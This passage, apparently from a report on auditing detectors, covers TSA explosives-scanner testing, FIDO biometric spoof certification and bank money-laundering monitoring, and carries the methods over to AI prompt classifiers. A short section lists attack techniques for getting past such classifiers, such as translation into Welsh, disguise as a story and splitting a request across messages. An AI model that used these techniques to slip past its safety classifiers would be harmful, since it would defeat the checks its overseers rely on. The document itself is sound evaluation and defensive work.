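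| Self-diagnosis | Airport | Nothing; the machine measures its own voltages and currents | Continuously |

Tests further down the table cost less but provide weaker evidence that a machine detects bombs. A simulated explosive has to match the property the scanner measures. A block with the right nitrogen content could stand in for an explosive in a scanner that measures nitrogen, but might look nothing like one in an X-ray image. The 1993 protocol therefore has testers put the explosive and then its substitute in the same place in the same bag, take ten readings of each and compare them. The lower tests also depend on the assumption that a machine with good resolution and steady voltages still detects explosives.

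For verification, the National Research Council suggested a set of 430 bags, a fifth of the certification set. The smaller set would make the standard error of the estimated rates about 2.2 (√5) times larger. The FAA would run the set through the certified machine and later through the installed one, and would accept the installed machine unless it performed significantly worse than the certified one.

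That rule again puts the burden of proof on the inspector. Suppose half the bags contain simulated explosives and the certified machine detects 90% of them. If the inspector treats the two runs as independent samples, the installed unit can score almost five percentage points lower and still pass, so a unit whose detection rate had fallen to 85% would pass nearly half the time. With only 40 simulated explosives, the allowance grows to 11 points, so an inspector who runs a smaller test is more likely to approve a bad machine. The FAA could avoid this by requiring evidence that the unit is no more than, say, five points worse than the certified one, but that would take many more bags.

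False alarms are easier to track because nearly every bag that passes through an airport scanner contains no explosives. Even so, the National Research Council advised against using a machine's daily false alarm rate as grounds for withdrawing it. Passengers at one airport may pack differently from the people who filled the test bags, so a high rate should prompt a retest with the standard set.

The other half of the 1998 plan was to control changes. The manufacturer would classify each proposed change by whether it was likely to affect performance, and an outside auditor would review the classifications. A change likely to affect performance would need a retesting plan and the agreement of the FAA and the airlines. Software needed special care because a vendor could alter it remotely without the airport noticing. The National Research Council recommended storing the scans from the certification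 test so that the FAA could run new software on them and compare its decisions with the old software's. The FAA would withhold these scans from manufacturers, who would get a different set for development. An AI developer could do the same with stored requests whenever it updated a classifier, and this would cost far less than an airport test.

The National Research Council also warned that an audit of a manufacturer's quality system can show that the manufacturer follows its system, but does not show that the system produces scanners good enough to certify. Similarly, a SOC 2 auditor who confirms that engineers review a classifier every week has not shown that the classifier performs well enough.

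### What a daily calibration check can show

The TSA did not follow the full plan. GAO found in 2019 that the agency relied on certification before installation and calibration afterwards, and that neither ensured that scanners in airports still met the detection requirements.

To calibrate a checked-baggage scanner, an officer runs a kit of items with various densities through it and checks that the monitor displays them correctly. This can reveal a dead detector or a badly adjusted image. It can't measure the detection rate, because the kit is always the same and doesn't test whether the machine detects explosives in a range of packed suitcases. GAO pointed out that a machine could pass calibration even after its detection had deteriorated. Sending a classifier the same well-known attack every morning would be an equivalent test.

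In 2015 and 2016, the Department of Homeland Security removed a sample of trace detectors and bottled-liquid scanners from airports and tested them in the laboratory. Some units of both kinds no longer met the requirement for detection, false alarms or both, and one trace detector had a detection rate much lower than required. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) did not report how many units failed, so its findings can't be used to estimate the failure rate for the whole fleet. They do show that a model can remain certified while some of its units would fail the certification test.

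TSA officials blamed poor maintenance and said they had introduced better controls. Without retesting, they couldn't know whether the controls had worked. They also argued that airports have several layers of security, so another layer can catch what a scanner misses. That is a fair argument about the risk to an aircraft, but it isn't evidence that the scanner meets its own requirement.

A scanner in perfect condition can also become outdated as threats change. GAO reviewed new detection standards and found that the TSA took two to seven years to put them into effect. In June 2019 the TSA was updating only 62% of its carry-on X-ray machines, because only one of its two manufacturers had a certified upgrade.

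### What the TSA has done since

The TSA agreed to develop and carry out a process for checking installed scanners. It adopted a policy in 2020 and revised it in 2023, and GAO has closed its recommendation to develop a process. The revised policy calls for a review of each technology every two to three years, though managers can justify a different interval. AIUC-1, a certification scheme for AI agents, calls for quarterly retesting.

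GAO's recommendation to carry out the process remains open. According to GAO's updates, the TSA says it can't test installed scanners with live or simulated explosives, so it measures the components that detection depends on. For checked-baggage scanners it has used a national standard for image quality. GAO called this notable progress but questioned whether the agency was collecting enough data. In February 2026 the TSA said it had also carried out an image-quality test on its body scanners and developed a test for its newer carry-on scanners. GAO was still waiting for the results, more than six years after its report.

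The TSA's routine field reviews therefore resemble the monitoring row of the 1998 table rather than the verification row. Image quality is worth measuring because a scanner with a blurred image will probably miss more explosives. But the agency can infer detection performance from an image score only if laboratory tests have shown how much detection falls as the image gets worse. Smith says the laboratory also does some testing after deployment to look for worn equipment and changes in what passengers carry.

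### Testing the whole checkpoint

In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, a miss rate of 96%. If the attempts had been a random sample, the upper 95% confidence bound on the share of such attempts that checkpoints stop would be about 11%.

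The laboratory and field tests measured different things, so the low field result does not show that the laboratory's figures were worthless. A scanner passes the laboratory test by raising an alarm, but a checkpoint stops an attacker only if the officer also takes the alarm seriously and the search finds the object. If a machine alarmed on 90% of the objects and officers found the object after only 5% of those alarms, the checkpoint would stop 4.5% of attempts, close to the reported 3 in 70. In one attempt that ABC News described, the investigator set off an alarm, but the officer who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

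The test objects and their placement also differed. Laboratory testers place specified explosives in a representative set of bags, whereas covert testers can choose objects and hiding places they expect to get past screening. Some of the objects in the covert tests were weapons, which explosives detectors are not designed to find.

The performance of trace detectors can depend heavily on staff. An officer has to swab the right part of the bag, the swab has to pick up the residue, and the machine has to recognise it. If these steps succeed 70%, 80% and 95% of the time, respectively, the process catches about 53% of contaminated bags. The National Research Council recommended testing each step separately, without telling officers which bags the testers had contaminated.

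The covert test results don't show that the machines were working properly either, since worn-out scanners could have contributed to the failures. Homeland Security officials evidently took this possibility seriously, because their response to the 2015 findings included laboratory tests of units from airports.

The inspector general ran another round of tests in 2017. ABC News reported a failure rate of around 80%, and the inspector general's public summary identified weaknesses in staff performance, equipment and procedures. Outsiders can't tell whether the drop from 96% reflects real improvement without knowing how many attempts the testers made and whether their methods were equally difficult in both rounds.

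Covert tests come closest to showing whether someone can get a bomb through a checkpoint, which is what passengers want to know. For the results to help fix the checkpoint as well, testers have to record what happened at each step, especially whether the machine raised an alarm. If it didn't, that is a reason to send the unit to the laboratory. If other units of the same model pass there, the type certificate can stand while the TSA repairs or replaces the faulty unit.

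## Fingerprint and face recognition: certifying resistance to spoofing

A fingerprint reader has to reject copies made of gelatin, silicone, wood glue or anything else that holds a ridge pattern. Nobody has a complete list of these materials, whereas the TSA can list the explosives it wants a scanner to find. Biometric laboratories therefore measure the success rate of each type of fake separately and fail a product if any one rate is too high.

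### Two matching errors and a separate attack

A phone's fingerprint reader compares the finger on its sensor with a stored record of the owner's finger, and unlocks the phone if the two are similar enough. It can make two errors. The false accept rate is the share of strangers' attempts that it accepts, and the false reject rate is the share of the owner's attempts that it rejects. For a control meant to keep intruders out, a false acceptance is a miss and a false rejection is a false alarm. (Biometrics specialists often call a false acceptance a false positive, because for them a positive result is a match.)

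The false accept rate covers only strangers who present their own finger or face. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rulebook for an industry body's certification programme, calls them "zero-effort" impostors and warns that the rate gives no information about a dedicated attacker. In a presentation attack, or spoof, such an attacker might hold a photograph of the owner up to the camera or press a gelatin copy of the owner's finger onto the sensor. A reader that accepts one stranger in 50,000 might accept a good gelatin copy almost every time, because the copy matches the stored record. Laboratories therefore measure a third rate, the share of spoofing attempts that succeed.

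### How the FIDO Alliance certifies a reader

The FIDO Alliance (2019) divides certification into six stages: application, qualification, biometric testing, laboratory report, certification request and issuance. The vendor hires a laboratory accredited by the alliance and gives it the product, test software and a document describing how manufacturers may build the product into devices. The vendor also chooses the threshold, which must stay the same throughout testing for all three error rates, so the vendor can't use a strict setting for spoofs and a lenient one for owners.

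The current requirements, dated January 2025, set these limits for biometric components:

| | BioLevel 1 | BioLevel 1+ | BioLevel 2 | BioLevel 2+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the matching test | 25 | 245 | 25 | 245 |
| False accept rate (80% upper bound) | 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |
| False reject rate (80% upper bound) | 7% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Spoof success rate for each type of fake (as observed) | 15% | 15% | 7% | 7% |

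One paragraph of the requirements instead assigns the 0.01% limit to BioLevels 2 and 2+, but the alliance's table and worked statistics match the figures above.

Each person enrols and then makes ten attempts to unlock the device under somewhat varied conditions, such as different lighting or finger pressure. The laboratory calculates the false reject rate from these attempts. It also stores them and later compares each one by computer with everybody else's record. With 245 people, this produces 245 × 244 × 10 = 597,800 comparisons between different people, from which the laboratory calculates the false accept rate.

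To get an upper bound, the laboratory uses a method called bootstrapping:

1. Draw 245 people at random from the 245 who took part, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each person drawn, draw a set of other people's records and a set of that person's attempts in the same way.
3. Calculate the false accept rate in this artificial sample.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times, and find the value that 80% of the results fall below.

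The product passes if this value is below the limit. Because the method resamples people and keeps each person's errors together, a few unusual people can widen the spread of results considerably.

Auditors more often use 95% confidence. At 80%, a product whose true error rate is exactly at the limit has about a one in five chance of passing, compared with one in twenty at 95%. In a FIDO Alliance simulation of 298,900 comparisons, the 80% bound reached the 0.01% limit at 23 false acceptances, and the 95% bound reached it at 17. The alliance argues that vendors build products with error rates well below the limit to avoid failing by chance. This is plausible, though less so for a vendor that can retest cheaply.

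If the laboratory sees no errors, it uses the zero-failure shortcut with 1.61/n in place of 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.2 is about −1.61. Twenty-five people form 300 pairs, so the bound on the false accept rate is 0.54%, far above the 0.01% that customers expect from a phone. At BioLevels 1 and 2, the vendor must therefore supply its own test data to support a rate of 0.01% or lower, and the laboratory checks that its results are consistent with the claim. With 25 people it has 6,000 comparisons, so even one false acceptance would contradict the claim. But a product with three times the claimed rate would still produce none about one time in six, if the comparisons were independent, so a certificate at these levels depends partly on the vendor's own data.

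### Why ten attempts by one person are not ten tests

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021) gives a rule of thumb, the rule of 30, for tests that do produce errors. A tester who observes at least 30 errors in independent trials can be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed one. For example, 30 false rejections in 3,000 trials give an observed rate of 1% and a range of 0.7% to 1.3%. The rule works because the standard error of a small error rate, as a fraction of that rate, is about one over the square root of the number of errors. For 30 errors this is 18%, and multiplying by 1.645 for 90% confidence gives 30%. Narrowing the range to within 10% of the observed rate takes about 260 errors. The rule helps testers plan the size of a test, but NIST (2015), the US standards institute, warns against reading it as an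 instruction to keep testing until 30 errors appear.

The rule of 30 and the 3/n shortcut both assume independent trials, and ISO/IEC warn that they overstate confidence in biometric results. Error rates vary from person to person. Specialists use "goats" for people whom a system often fails to recognise, "lambs" for those whose records strangers match easily, and "wolves" for those who easily match other people's records. If a goat with very dry fingers fails once, the next nine attempts will probably fail too, and they add little information about anyone else.

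Suppose n people make m attempts each, person i has aᵢ false rejections, and the overall false reject rate is p. ISO/IEC estimate the variance of p as

[Σaᵢ² / (nm²) − p²] / (n − 1).

Suppose 100 people make ten attempts each and 30 of the 1,000 attempts end in false rejection, so p is 3%. If 30 different people fail once each, the standard error is 0.46 percentage points. If three people fail all ten times, it is 1.7 points, the same as if each person had made only one attempt, so the extra 900 attempts don't make the estimate more precise.

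Recruiting enough people for fully independent comparisons is usually too expensive. Testing for a false accept rate of 0.1% under the rule of 30 takes 30,000 comparisons between different people, which would require 60,000 people if each could appear in only one pair. Laboratories therefore compare everyone with everyone else. ISO/IEC support this practice because it reduces uncertainty overall, even though the comparisons overlap. But a zero-failure bound that treats overlapping comparisons as independent is too low. The FIDO Alliance counts 245 people as 29,890 pairs, so a test with no false accepts gives an 80% upper confidence bound of 0.0054%. Only 122 of those pairs can be strictly independent, which would give a bound of 1.3%. The correct bound lies between the two, probably nearer the lower one if the overlapping pairs are only weakly correlated.

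The alliance also lets laboratories count up to four fingers from one person as separate test subjects if at least 123 people take part. ISO/IEC let testers enrol several fingers per person but say those fingers must not be treated as different people when calculating statistical significance. Someone with dry skin on one finger probably has it on the others, so a bootstrap that treats fingers as people is likely to give too low a bound.

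### Judging each type of fake separately

For the spoof test, the laboratory chooses 14 types of fake. Different recipes count as different types, even if both use gelatin. Six types are easy to make and eight are harder, and the laboratory tailors four of the harder ones to the product's technology. It makes one fake of each type for each of 15 people, or 210 fakes, and presents each fake ten times, so every type gets 150 attempts. Because a badly made fake would count in the product's favour, the laboratory first checks that the fakes are good enough to work, for example by using them to fool a reader that has no spoof detection.

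The product must meet the limit for every type of fake. At most 22 of the 150 attempts may succeed at BioLevels 1 and 1+, and at most 10 at BioLevels 2 and 2+. An average across types can mislead, as it could in the 1993 airport protocol. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) illustrates this with two imaginary systems that each face 100 attempts with each of ten types.

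| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, types 1 to 9 | 100% | 85% |
| Detection rate, type 10 | 0% | 85% |
| Average detection rate | 90% | 85% |
| Success rate of an attacker who uses the best type | 100% | 15% |

Although System 1 has the better average, it would be the better choice only if something else kept attackers from using type 10. ISO/IEC therefore define the spoof success rate separately for each type, and use the highest rate to summarise a group of types that need similar effort. Under the FIDO Alliance's test, a product that was always fooled by one type and never by the other 13 would have an average spoof success rate of 150/2,100, or 7.1%. This is less than half the 15% limit, but the product would fail because of that one type.

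The FIDO Alliance applies an 80% confidence bound to matching errors but none to spoofs. Ten successful spoofs in 150 attempts give an observed rate of 6.7%, but the upper 95% bound is about 11% even if the attempts are independent. With the 80% bound, the Alliance could allow only seven successes. However, having to pass 14 separate tests makes certification harder. A product with a true rate of 5% for every type of spoof would pass any single test 87% of the time but all 14 only 14% of the time. At 3%, it would pass all 14 about 92% of the time. A sensible vendor will therefore aim for a true rate well below 7%.

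The small number of people is more worrying. Suppose the fake of one person's finger works all ten times and the other 14 people's fakes never work. The product scores 10 out of 150 and passes, though one owner in 15 has no protection against that fake. The same score could also come from a product that exposes every owner to a 7% risk on each attempt. An attacker with five attempts before the phone asks for a PIN would then succeed about 30% of the time (1 − 0.93⁵). A buyer can't tell these two products apart without results for each person.

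### Levels of attacker effort

An attacker with enough time and money can spoof almost any fingerprint or face reader, so certifiers limit how much attacker effort they test against. ISO/IEC's measure of this effort is "attack potential", which depends on the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. The FIDO Alliance reduces it to three levels, and an attack moves up a level if it is demanding in even one respect.

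| | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day | Up to a week | More than a week |
| Skill | Layperson | Proficient | Expert |
| Equipment | Standard | Some specialised | Specialised or custom-made |
| Fingerprint example | Paper print of a mark left on the phone | Gelatin cast from a mould | Model with sweat or blood flow |
| Face example | Photo from social media | Video of the person, or a paper mask | Silicone mask |

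The six easy types of fake come from effort level A and the eight harder ones from level B. The alliance defines level C but doesn't test it. Its certification levels are easy to confuse with these effort levels. BioLevel 2 uses the same fakes as BioLevel 1 but allows them to succeed less often. In the laboratory iBeta's own scheme, "Level 2" means harder fakes. Its Level 2 test used five types, such as silicone and latex masks, with up to $300 of materials for each, and allowed only 1% of attempts to succeed, according to its *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022). A buyer could easily assume that "Level 2" means the same thing on both certificates.

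An attack's level can also fall as tools improve and knowledge spreads. In 2023 the alliance added deepfake videos to levels A and B. A cheap tool that animates a single photograph is now in level A, while more sophisticated deepfakes are still in level C.

### What the certificate leaves out

A certificate provides little evidence about fakes that the laboratory didn't test. ISO/IEC point out that small changes in a fake's thickness, moisture, age or mixture can affect detection, so it would be easy to define tens of thousands of types from existing materials. Error rates from even hundreds of thousands of attempts with those types would not apply to the next new material. ISO/IEC (2024) have raised the recommended minimum for mobile devices from three types to six, which is an improvement but still a tiny share of the possible types. A fake's success rate also depends on the tester's skill,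 so two laboratories may get different rates with the same type, and a rate above zero proves only that the fake can work.

The FIDO Alliance also excludes some attacks that already exist, including moulds that a person makes by pressing a finger directly into silicone and twins trying to unlock each other's phones. As in the airport protocol, vendors can tune their products to the test because laboratories send them the recipes well in advance.

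For face recognition over the internet, the most important gap in certification is probably injection attacks. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds a deepfake video directly into the software as if it had come from the camera. This avoids any defence that depends on spotting a screen or a mask, as it could if the attacker held the same video up to the camera (a presentation attack). The FIDO Alliance excludes injection from its spoof tests. Its separate programme for remote face verification, covered in Biometric Update's 2024 launch report, *FIDO Alliance launches comprehensive selfie biometric IDV certification program*, adds a 4% limit on spoof success across all types. For injection, it requires only that the vendor document its protections and that the laboratory check the documents. This produces no miss rate, as with a SOC 2 control that specifies only that a classifier runs.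 The alliance says future drafts may include penetration testing.

Other organisations moved faster in 2025 and 2026. The US government's revised digital identity guidelines, NIST SP 800-63-4, introduced controls against injection attacks and forged media, according to the face verification company iProov (2025). iProov also says that in September 2025 its product passed a test by the laboratory Ingenium Biometrics at the "High" level of CEN TS 18099, a European specification for injection attacks. iBeta's *Independent Biometrics Testing & Certifications* now also advertises injection testing. CEN's *Personal identification* (2026), a draft from March, proposes requirements for face recognition products. Buyers who want evidence about both kinds of attack currently must look for two separate tests.

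### Applying the method to text classifiers

Much of this method would work for a classifier that screens prompts. Testers can fix the threshold, group attacks by technique, report a miss rate for each group and judge the classifier on the highest rate. Before testing the classifier, they can try each attack on the AI model alone, as laboratories try fakes on an unprotected reader, and discard attacks that produce nothing harmful. They can also bootstrap over attack ideas rather than individual prompts, since rewordings of one idea resemble repeated attempts by one person.

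Deciding what counts as a type of attack is the hard part. A laboratory can follow a recipe for gelatin fingerprints, but a harmful request that someone translates into Welsh, disguises as a story and splits across two messages belongs to at least three types at once. The choice of types can also decide the result. Suppose a classifier misses all 50 attacks in Welsh and none of 450 attacks in nine other languages. If the tester treats "translation" as one type, the miss rate for that type is 10%. If each language is a type, the worst miss rate is 100%. A developer that chooses the types after seeing the results could make almost any classifier look acceptable.

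Effort levels need more changes to suit text classifiers. A spoofer must obtain each victim's fingerprint or photograph and make a new fake, whereas anyone can copy a text attack for free. An attack that takes an expert three weeks to find could therefore drop from level C to level A on the day someone publishes it. The FIDO Alliance adapted its scoring system from a European project that rates the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of using it. The alliance dropped this distinction for simplicity, but a certifier of text classifiers would need it, and could measure the effort of finding an attack in hours of expert testing.

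A certifier of text classifiers shouldn't send the attack recipes to the developer in advance. It could fix the attack groups before the test, keep the prompts secret and ask some testers to look for attacks outside those groups. If these testers often succeeded, the certifier would know that the groups were badly incomplete, although it still couldn't calculate a miss rate for attacks that nobody had thought of.

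## Bank transaction monitoring: estimating what a detector missed

A bank that monitors payments for money laundering doesn't know how many of them are criminal, whereas a biometric laboratory knows how many attacks a fingerprint reader faced because it makes the fakes itself. If the bank's software leads investigators to 500 suspicious payments in a year, those could be nearly all the suspicious payments or one in ten. To find out, the bank has to look for suspicious payments among those the software let through.

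### How banks screen payments

New York's banking rules, as reproduced on the legal website Justia, describe two kinds of screening. A filtering programme compares names and accounts with US sanctions lists and stops prohibited payments. Transaction monitoring looks for signs of money laundering in completed payments. For monitoring, the bank writes detection scenarios, each with a threshold. One scenario might raise an alert whenever a customer receives more than $10,000 from abroad in a week. An investigator reviews the alert and decides whether to file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury.

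An auditor could use a test of one to check that the $10,000 rule runs correctly. But a transaction's amount is only a rough sign of crime, so the rule flags many innocent customers and misses launderers who receive $9,000. Monitoring is therefore a statistical control even if every scenario follows fixed logic.

The right answers are also less certain than in an explosives test, because a suspicious activity report records a suspicion and the bank may never learn whether there was a crime. So a "miss" usually means a payment that an investigator would have reported if the software had raised an alert.

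### What the law asks banks to certify

Part 504 of New York's banking rules requires a bank's board or a senior officer to submit a compliance finding on the bank's screening programme by 15 April each year, and requires the bank to keep the supporting records for five years (New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, *Annual Board Resolution or Senior Officer(s) Compliance Finding*). The signatories state that they have taken all necessary steps to confirm that the programme complies and that, to the best of their knowledge, it does. The first findings were due in April 2018 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NYDFS Issues Regulation Addressing Anti-Money Laundering Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Requirements*, 2016).

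Part 504 requires a "reasonably designed" programme but doesn't set an error rate, so an officer could truthfully certify a programme that misses most laundering. The rule still requires more than the SOC 2 criteria do. The bank must test its scenarios before and after putting them into use, document the assumptions behind each threshold, and keep analysing whether the thresholds still make sense. If it finds that something needs material improvement, it must record the problem and its plans to fix it, and let the state's regulator inspect the record.

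A Federal Reserve letter called SR 11-7 was the main federal guidance on banks' statistical models from 2011. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it, along with a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, accompanies its cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and recommends validating models, monitoring them and comparing their outputs with real outcomes. That comparison is difficult for money laundering because a bank mostly sees outcomes for payments it has investigated. The guidance doesn't set an error rate, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act on unsafe practices.

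The new guidance excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A bank whose $10,000 threshold came from a manager's guess could argue that the rule isn't a model. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it wouldn't cover an agent that reviewed the alerts. The regulators plan to request information about both technologies, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

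### Sampling just below the threshold

Banks commonly check a threshold by investigating payments that fell just short of it. Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems* calls this a below-the-line test. For the $10,000 rule, a bank could proceed as follows:

1. Lower the threshold to $8,000 in a test copy of the system and rerun a past period's payments. Protiviti's *Tuning Suspicious Transaction Monitoring Scenarios* describes this step.
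2. Collect the cases that raise an alert at $8,000 but didn't at $10,000.
3. Draw a random sample of them, and ideally mix it with ordinary alerts so that investigators can't tell which is which.
4. Ask the investigators whether each case deserves a report.
5. Multiply the share that do by the number of cases in the band.
6. If the share is high, lower the real threshold and test the next band down.

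Suppose the band holds 4,000 cases and investigators would report 20 cases from a sample of 200. The bank has missed about 400 reportable cases in that band, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 250 to 600.

U.S. Bank ran such tests from 2007 to April 2012. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank capped the number of alerts from its six most productive scenarios, which allowed it to employ fewer investigators. In November 2011, its staff calculated that half the below-threshold transactions they had sampled over the past year had led to suspicious activity reports. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) reports figures as high as 80% in other rounds. Staff asked for lower thresholds, but the bank stopped the tests instead. Its parent company later agreed to a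 $528 million penalty. FinCEN also penalised a bank official whom subordinates and regulators had warned about the caps.

The tests had worked, but managers mishandled the results. An auditor should therefore ask which tests a bank has stopped, review the ones it still runs, and check who runs them. In 2010 a federal regulator found that the person who had validated U.S. Bank's monitoring software wasn't independent, because his main job involved running it.

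Results from just below the threshold are weak evidence about payments further below it. When U.S. Bank re-examined six months of activity, it generated 24,179 additional alerts and filed 2,121 reports, or about one for every 11 alerts. One report can cover several alerts, so this isn't directly comparable with the 50% rate in the earlier tests. But the yield probably falls with distance from the threshold, so a bank that applied the 50% rate to every payment it hadn't flagged would greatly overestimate its misses.

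The sample also leaves out payments that never reach the software. U.S. Bank let non-customers send money from its branches through a large money transmitter but didn't feed those transfers into its monitoring system, so changing the threshold couldn't have caught them. The bank later found over $12 million in suspicious transfers of this kind in a six-month period. As with the email classifier's logs, an auditor should first check that the software examined every payment.

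### The elusion test

Lawyers use a version of the test that covers everything the software did not select. In a large lawsuit, one side may have to hand over every relevant document among millions of emails. Software selects the likely ones for lawyers to read, and the lawyers then check a random sample of the rest. This is called an elusion test, and the elusion rate is the share of the unread documents that are relevant.

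*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) shows what such a test can guarantee. It first proves that reviewing only the flagged items can't establish an upper limit on the number of misses, because the results would be the same whether none or all of the unflagged items were relevant.

To run the test, the auditor draws n of the N passed items at random, without replacement, and counts the bad ones, k. The upper bound on the total number of misses, M, is the largest number for which a sample with k or fewer bad items would still have at least a 5% probability. If reviewers have also examined every flagged item and confirmed C of them as bad, then with 95% confidence

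recall ≥ C / (C + M).

For a sample with no bad items, M is approximately N times the zero-failure bound.

The guarantee holds only if the bank finalizes the detector and the sampling plan before anyone sees the labels. If the bank uses a sample to tune its thresholds, it has to draw a new one to show that the new thresholds work.

A bank may also want to certify the highest of several thresholds that meets a target, because a higher threshold means fewer alerts to investigate. Testing ten thresholds separately gives it ten chances to pass one by luck. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% risk by ten, which raises the number of clean items needed to show an elusion rate below 1% from 299 to 528 for each threshold. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a procedure that avoids this increase when the bank has set the target in advance. The bank tests the lowest threshold first, moves upwards,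 stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. Misses can only increase as the threshold rises, so the bank certifies a bad threshold only if it wrongly passes the first one that exceeds the target. It can therefore use the full 5% risk at every step.

### Why 3,000 clean items prove so little

Suppose a detector caught 500 attacks and passed 1,000,000 items. An auditor draws 3,000 of the passed items at random and finds nothing bad. The zero-failure bound on the share of bad items is about 0.1%, which is about 1,000 of the million passed items. Since the detector may have missed up to about 1,000 attacks, the auditor has shown only that recall exceeds about 33% (500 out of 1,500).

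To show 95% recall, the auditor has to rule out more than 26 misses, because 500/526 is just over 95%. The table shows how large a clean sample this requires.

| Passed items examined, none bad | Misses still possible | Recall is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 998 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 62% |
| 30,000 | 100 | 83% |
| 114,000 | 26 | 95% |

The last figure comes from the ordinary formula, which assumes an infinite pool. An auditor who samples a tenth of the pool without replacement learns slightly more from each item, so needs fewer of them, about 105,000. Reviewing these at five minutes each would take one person nearly five years. If exactly one of the first 3,000 items were bad, the possible misses would rise to about 1,600 and the guaranteed recall would fall to 24%.

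An elusion test is much more informative when bad items are common. In Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's worked example, software flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences for review. Reviewers find no relevant sentences in a sample of 300 passed sentences and 100 in a sample of 500 flagged ones. With 95% joint confidence, at most 853 relevant sentences remain among those passed and at least 4,983 are among those flagged, so recall is at least 85%. This bound is higher than in the previous example because the possible misses, though similar in number, are few relative to 4,983, whereas the previous example had 998 possible misses against 500.

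Cleverer sampling can't solve this problem by itself. Suppose an audit has to be valid wherever the misses are hidden, with at most a chance δ of wrongly certifying that there are fewer than m of them. It should also fail to certify a perfect detector with a probability of at most β. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that, when there are no misses, such an audit must examine at least

(1 − β − δ) × N / m

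passed items on average, even if the auditor chooses each item in the light of the earlier results. With δ at 5%, β at 10% and m at 27, the minimum in the example is about 31,000. Any method that needs far fewer labels must therefore assume something about the attacks or the detector.

### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

If the detector gives every item a score, many of its misses may lie just below the threshold. The auditor can divide the passed items into groups by score, sample the suspicious groups heavily, and weight each miss by the number of items it represents. If group s contains N_s items and the auditor finds k_s misses in a random sample of n_s, then

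estimated misses = Σ N_s × k_s / n_s.

Suppose 10,000 of the million passed items scored just below the threshold and contain 80 attacks, while the other 990,000 contain 20. An auditor who samples 3,000 items from the whole million has a 74% chance of finding no attacks. An auditor who instead samples 2,000 from the near-threshold group and 1,000 from the rest can expect to find about 16 attacks in the near-threshold group. Each sampled item in that group represents five, so the auditor would estimate about 80 missed attacks there, with a standard error of about 18.

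The 1,000 items from the other group will probably contain no attacks. The estimated total of missed attacks is then also 80, which puts recall at 500/580, or 86%. The true recall is 500/600, or 83%, so the estimate is close.

The guarantee is much worse. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's method for grouped samples divides the 5% risk between the groups and adds their upper bounds. Here the bounds are about 130 misses near the threshold and 3,650 elsewhere, so the auditor can guarantee a recall of only about 12%. An ordinary clean sample of 3,000 would have guaranteed 33%. Moving labels towards the threshold improves the estimate if the misses are there, but leaves the auditor knowing less about the other transactions. Below-threshold testing is the extreme case because it takes no sample from lower scores.

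The estimate can also be unstable. If one of the 1,000 low-scoring items is an attack, it represents 990 items, and the estimated total jumps from 80 to 1,070. The formula is unbiased only if the auditor counts such finds in full rather than dismissing them as flukes.

This method is most reliable when the misses are mostly borderline cases. That assumption is least likely to hold for the most capable attackers, because an attacker who studies the detector will aim for the lowest score possible.

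### Planting known cases

The auditor can avoid the search for rare misses by planting attacks. A bank could write fictional laundering schemes into a copy of its payment data and count how many its software flags. If it flags t of T planted cases,

estimated recall = t / T,

and if the software also caught C real cases, the estimated number of real misses is C × (T − t) / t. With 90 of 100 planted cases flagged, estimated recall is 90%, and the 95% lower bound is about 84%. If the software had caught 500 real cases, it would have missed about 56.

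An auditor can support a claim of 95% recall with 59 planted cases, all caught, whereas an elusion test would need 105,000 clean items. But the auditor has to assume that the planted cases are as hard to detect as real ones. Suppose the software catches 90% of schemes of the kinds the bank thought of and 20% of all others, and that half of real schemes are among those others. Real recall is then 55%, and the auditor could not discover this by planting more cases of the familiar kinds.

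Old suspicious activity reports are convenient test cases, but many exist only because the software raised an alert, so they are a poor test of what it misses. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari make the same point about any collection of bad items that reviewers found only by checking flagged ones. Better sources include cases that came from staff, police inquiries or other banks.

An auditor can also make small changes to real cases and check whether the altered versions get past the detector. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari propose deciding in advance how to generate these variants, for example with a program that changes spellings or rewords sentences, and then counting the cases for which at least one variant escapes detection. If no variant of any of 300 cases escapes, the auditor can be 97.5% confident that at most 1.2% of such cases have an escaping variant. This bound applies only to the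 changes that the generator makes.

### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. An auditor can do something similar with two detectors that screen the same transactions.

Suppose detector A catches 80 attacks, detector B catches 60, and 40 of these are the same attacks. A caught 40 of B's 60, or two thirds. If B's catches are a fair sample of all attacks, A also caught two thirds of the total, which must therefore be 120. In general,

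estimated total = (caught by A × caught by B) / caught by both.

Together the detectors caught 100 different attacks, so the estimate implies that another 20 got past both. Reviewers have to confirm that all 100 catches are real, but they don't have to search the traffic that the detectors let through.

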